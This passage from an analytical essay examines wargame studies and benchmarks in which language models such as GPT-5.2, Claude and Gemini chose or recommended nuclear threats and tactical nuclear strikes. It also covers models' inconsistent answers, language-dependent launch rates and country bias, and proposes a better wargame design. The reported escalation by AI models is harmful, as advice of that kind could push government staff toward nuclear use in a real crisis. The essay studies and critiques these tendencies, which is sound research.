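| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | Two, both by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | One, by choice |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it usually went no further than nuclear posturing, and it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one game out of six. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted that it would avoid nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 then chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

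No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. Of the 268 nuclear-level actions with an observable response that Payne counted, only a quarter were followed by the opponent de-escalating.

Payne's most quoted figure is that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. It appears to count every choice at or above a certain level, and two of the options above that level are threats to destroy cities, so the share of games in which someone fired a nuclear weapon may be somewhat lower.

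The effect of deadlines is also less certain than it looks, because no scenario appears both with and without one. In the first-strike scenario, the models read that the side that strikes first will probably survive and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In the regime-survival scenario, they read that all options must be considered. This wording might lead a model to escalate even if it had unlimited time. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the wording from that of the deadline, but argues that the models' consistency across scenarios suggests the deadline was the cause. A cleaner test would run each scenario twice, with the deadline as the only difference.

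The rules also rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. A model lost some of its forces in nuclear combat but was not penalised for civilian deaths. A refusal to make concessions therefore reflects the scoring as much as the model.

Later tests help show which of Payne's results depend on the set-up. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, in many variants and five times each, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

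This is less at odds with Payne's finding than it seems, because each of his games gave models many chances to use nuclear weapons. An average game had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The reward for escalating, and each side's reactions to the other, could account for the remaining difference.

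Jensen and colleagues also found that a model often gives inconsistent answers to the same question. When they put each crisis question to a model five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Replaying a set of 21 games, most of them played only once, could therefore change the result noticeably.

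*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models, including newer versions of Claude, in four languages on whether to launch a nuclear strike. A nuclear state had reached the final round of a board game against a rival that could not retaliate, and the instructions said that its leaders expected to win. Four models, including GPT-5.2, launched in more than 80 percent of runs in every scenario and language. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese.

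Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 percent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. So with some models, two countries could buy identical software and receive different advice because their staffs work in different languages, although most of the models showed no such effect.

### Whether models favour particular countries

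Models might also treat countries differently. Jensen and colleagues placed each of the nine nuclear powers in the same crisis scenarios, changing only the name. On average, the eight models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. An earlier evaluation based on United Nations Security Council records found that models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. The nuclear results only partly fit this pattern, since France ranked with Russia, and China came just below the United Kingdom.

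Differences between countries may reflect their real policies rather than bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a sample of the models' reasons, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The study did not put the same questions to human experts, so it cannot show which differences are justified.

Using the North Korean result to support the theory that insecure autocracies are the most dangerous would be circular, because the models learned about North Korea from text that includes news reports, strategic analysis and probably the theory itself. If most authors believe that North Korea would use nuclear weapons early, a model can reproduce their belief without adding any evidence for it.

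For the same reason, Payne's games are weak evidence of how states behave. Payne hopes that models could become a tool for studying crises once researchers have checked them against patterns of human reasoning. Researchers cannot yet do this for nuclear crises between AI-equipped states, because there have been none. His two states also have the same problem as the nine real nuclear-armed states. Alpha has an elected leader, a large nuclear arsenal that is hard to destroy and a cautious temperament, while Beta has a party leader, a smaller and more vulnerable arsenal and a risk-taking temperament. Any of these could explain a difference in how Alpha and Beta behave.

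The simulations are better evidence about software that a government might use. If a staff asked a language model for options in a crisis, the model's tendency to suggest nuclear threats, or to change its answer from one run to the next, would directly affect the advice they received. The effect on decisions would depend on the staff, who might ignore the advice, as the players in the nuclear command exercise did, or accept it too readily.

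### When the desire to escalate comes first

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge raised a different objection in a 2019 article on technology and escalation in the Cold War. According to Krause and colleagues, she concluded that new technology is only sometimes necessary for escalation and hardly ever sufficient. Part of the reason is that a government that already wants an aggressive strategy may look for the technology to carry it out, in which case the weapon appears before the escalation without having caused it.

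Comparing states that own a military AI system with states that don't can be misleading if aggressive states are more likely to buy it. Suppose 50 aggressive states each have a 20 percent chance of escalating in a crisis and 50 cautious states each have a 5 percent chance, whatever weapons they own. If 40 of the aggressive states and 10 of the cautious ones buy a new AI system, about 17 percent of the buyers will escalate, against 8 percent of the rest. The system will appear to double the risk even though it has no effect.

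If Horowitz is right that states adopt riskier systems when they are less confident they could retaliate, the states with the riskiest systems will also be the ones that were already in the most danger. It is therefore hard to tell from comparing real states how much of the danger the systems caused.

Random assignment removes this problem inside a game because teams do not choose their own technology, so the exploit in Schneider and colleagues' game did change what teams did. But the game also gives Talmadge slight support. Almost a third of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans for the severe crisis anyway, which suggests that they wanted to attack the rival's nuclear forces and looked for a tool to do it.

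Both accounts may be true, since aggressive governments may seek a technology that then makes them bolder. The objection is strongest against claims that a new weapon will destabilise any pair of rivals. It is weaker where states adopt AI for other reasons, such as making logistics cheaper, or get it in a commercial product that everyone has bought, and only later find that it helps track missiles.

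### A game that could isolate one factor

A wargame could fill the eight boxes that contain almost no real states. It could vary a state's regime and its rival's weapons independently of each other. Half of the teams would play an elected government that trusts its officers, and the other half would play a ruler who has survived a coup attempt and purged his generals. Everything else would be the same for both, including the armed forces, the territory at stake and an evenly matched conventional balance, so that autocracy would not coincide with conventional weakness.

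Each state has 100 mobile launchers. The rival can have AI software that raises its chance of finding and tracking a launcher from 0.5 to 0.9, faster missiles that raise its chance of hitting one from 0.5 to 0.9, both, or neither. Every team learns how many of its launchers its staff expect to survive an attack.

| Rival's weapons | Launchers expected to survive, out of 100 | Teams playing the elected government | Teams playing the purging ruler |
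|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75 | 15 | 15 |
| AI tracking only | 55 | 15 | 15 |
| Fast missiles only | 55 | 15 | 15 |
| Both | 19 | 15 | 15 |

Before the first game, the researchers would publish their main outcome, which is whether a team hands launch authority to field commanders or to software. Both options would be on the list of actions, so nobody would have to infer them from written plans. Naming the main outcome in advance prevents the researchers from running many tests and emphasizing the one that happens to come out significant.

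The expected number of surviving launchers is the same for both halves, so comparing them shows the effect of regime type. If the purging rulers delegate more often to software and less often to officers, the result supports the argument that distrust drives automation. If the two halves behave alike but both automate more as the expected number of surviving launchers falls, confidence in retaliation is the better explanation.

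Comparing the two middle rows tests whether AI alarms people more than its military effect justifies. In both, 55 launchers are expected to survive, so any difference in behaviour would have to come from teams reacting differently to AI than to missiles.

The design needs 120 teams, about as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited in two years. With 60 teams for each regime, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in delegation from 20 to about 43 percent. The extra effect of combining AI with fast missiles is harder to detect because measuring it means comparing four groups of 30 teams. That effect would have to be about 47 percentage points to have the same chance of being detected. Detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many teams.

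To test Talmadge's objection, the researchers could also ask each team whether it wanted its own tracking software, then randomly choose which teams received it. Among teams that wanted the software, comparing those that received it with those that did not would show the effect of having it. Among teams that received it, comparing those that had wanted it with those that had not would show how far teams were already inclined to use it.

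Players told to act as a ruler who carries out purges might also imagine a weaker army or a more irrational leader, whatever the briefing said, so the researchers should ask them afterwards what they had assumed. Before the game, researchers could have language models answer draft briefings thousands of times to find wording that pushes answers in one direction, but the models could not replace the players.

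Service culture is the hardest condition to assign at random, because it develops over a long military career and can't be instilled in a three-hour game. Researchers could instead recruit serving Patriot and Aegis crews, show both the same simulated radar picture and randomly vary whether the machine's advice is correct. The two groups would still differ in more than culture, since they chose their services and trained on different equipment, but they would share a government and, unlike in real operations, face the same threat.
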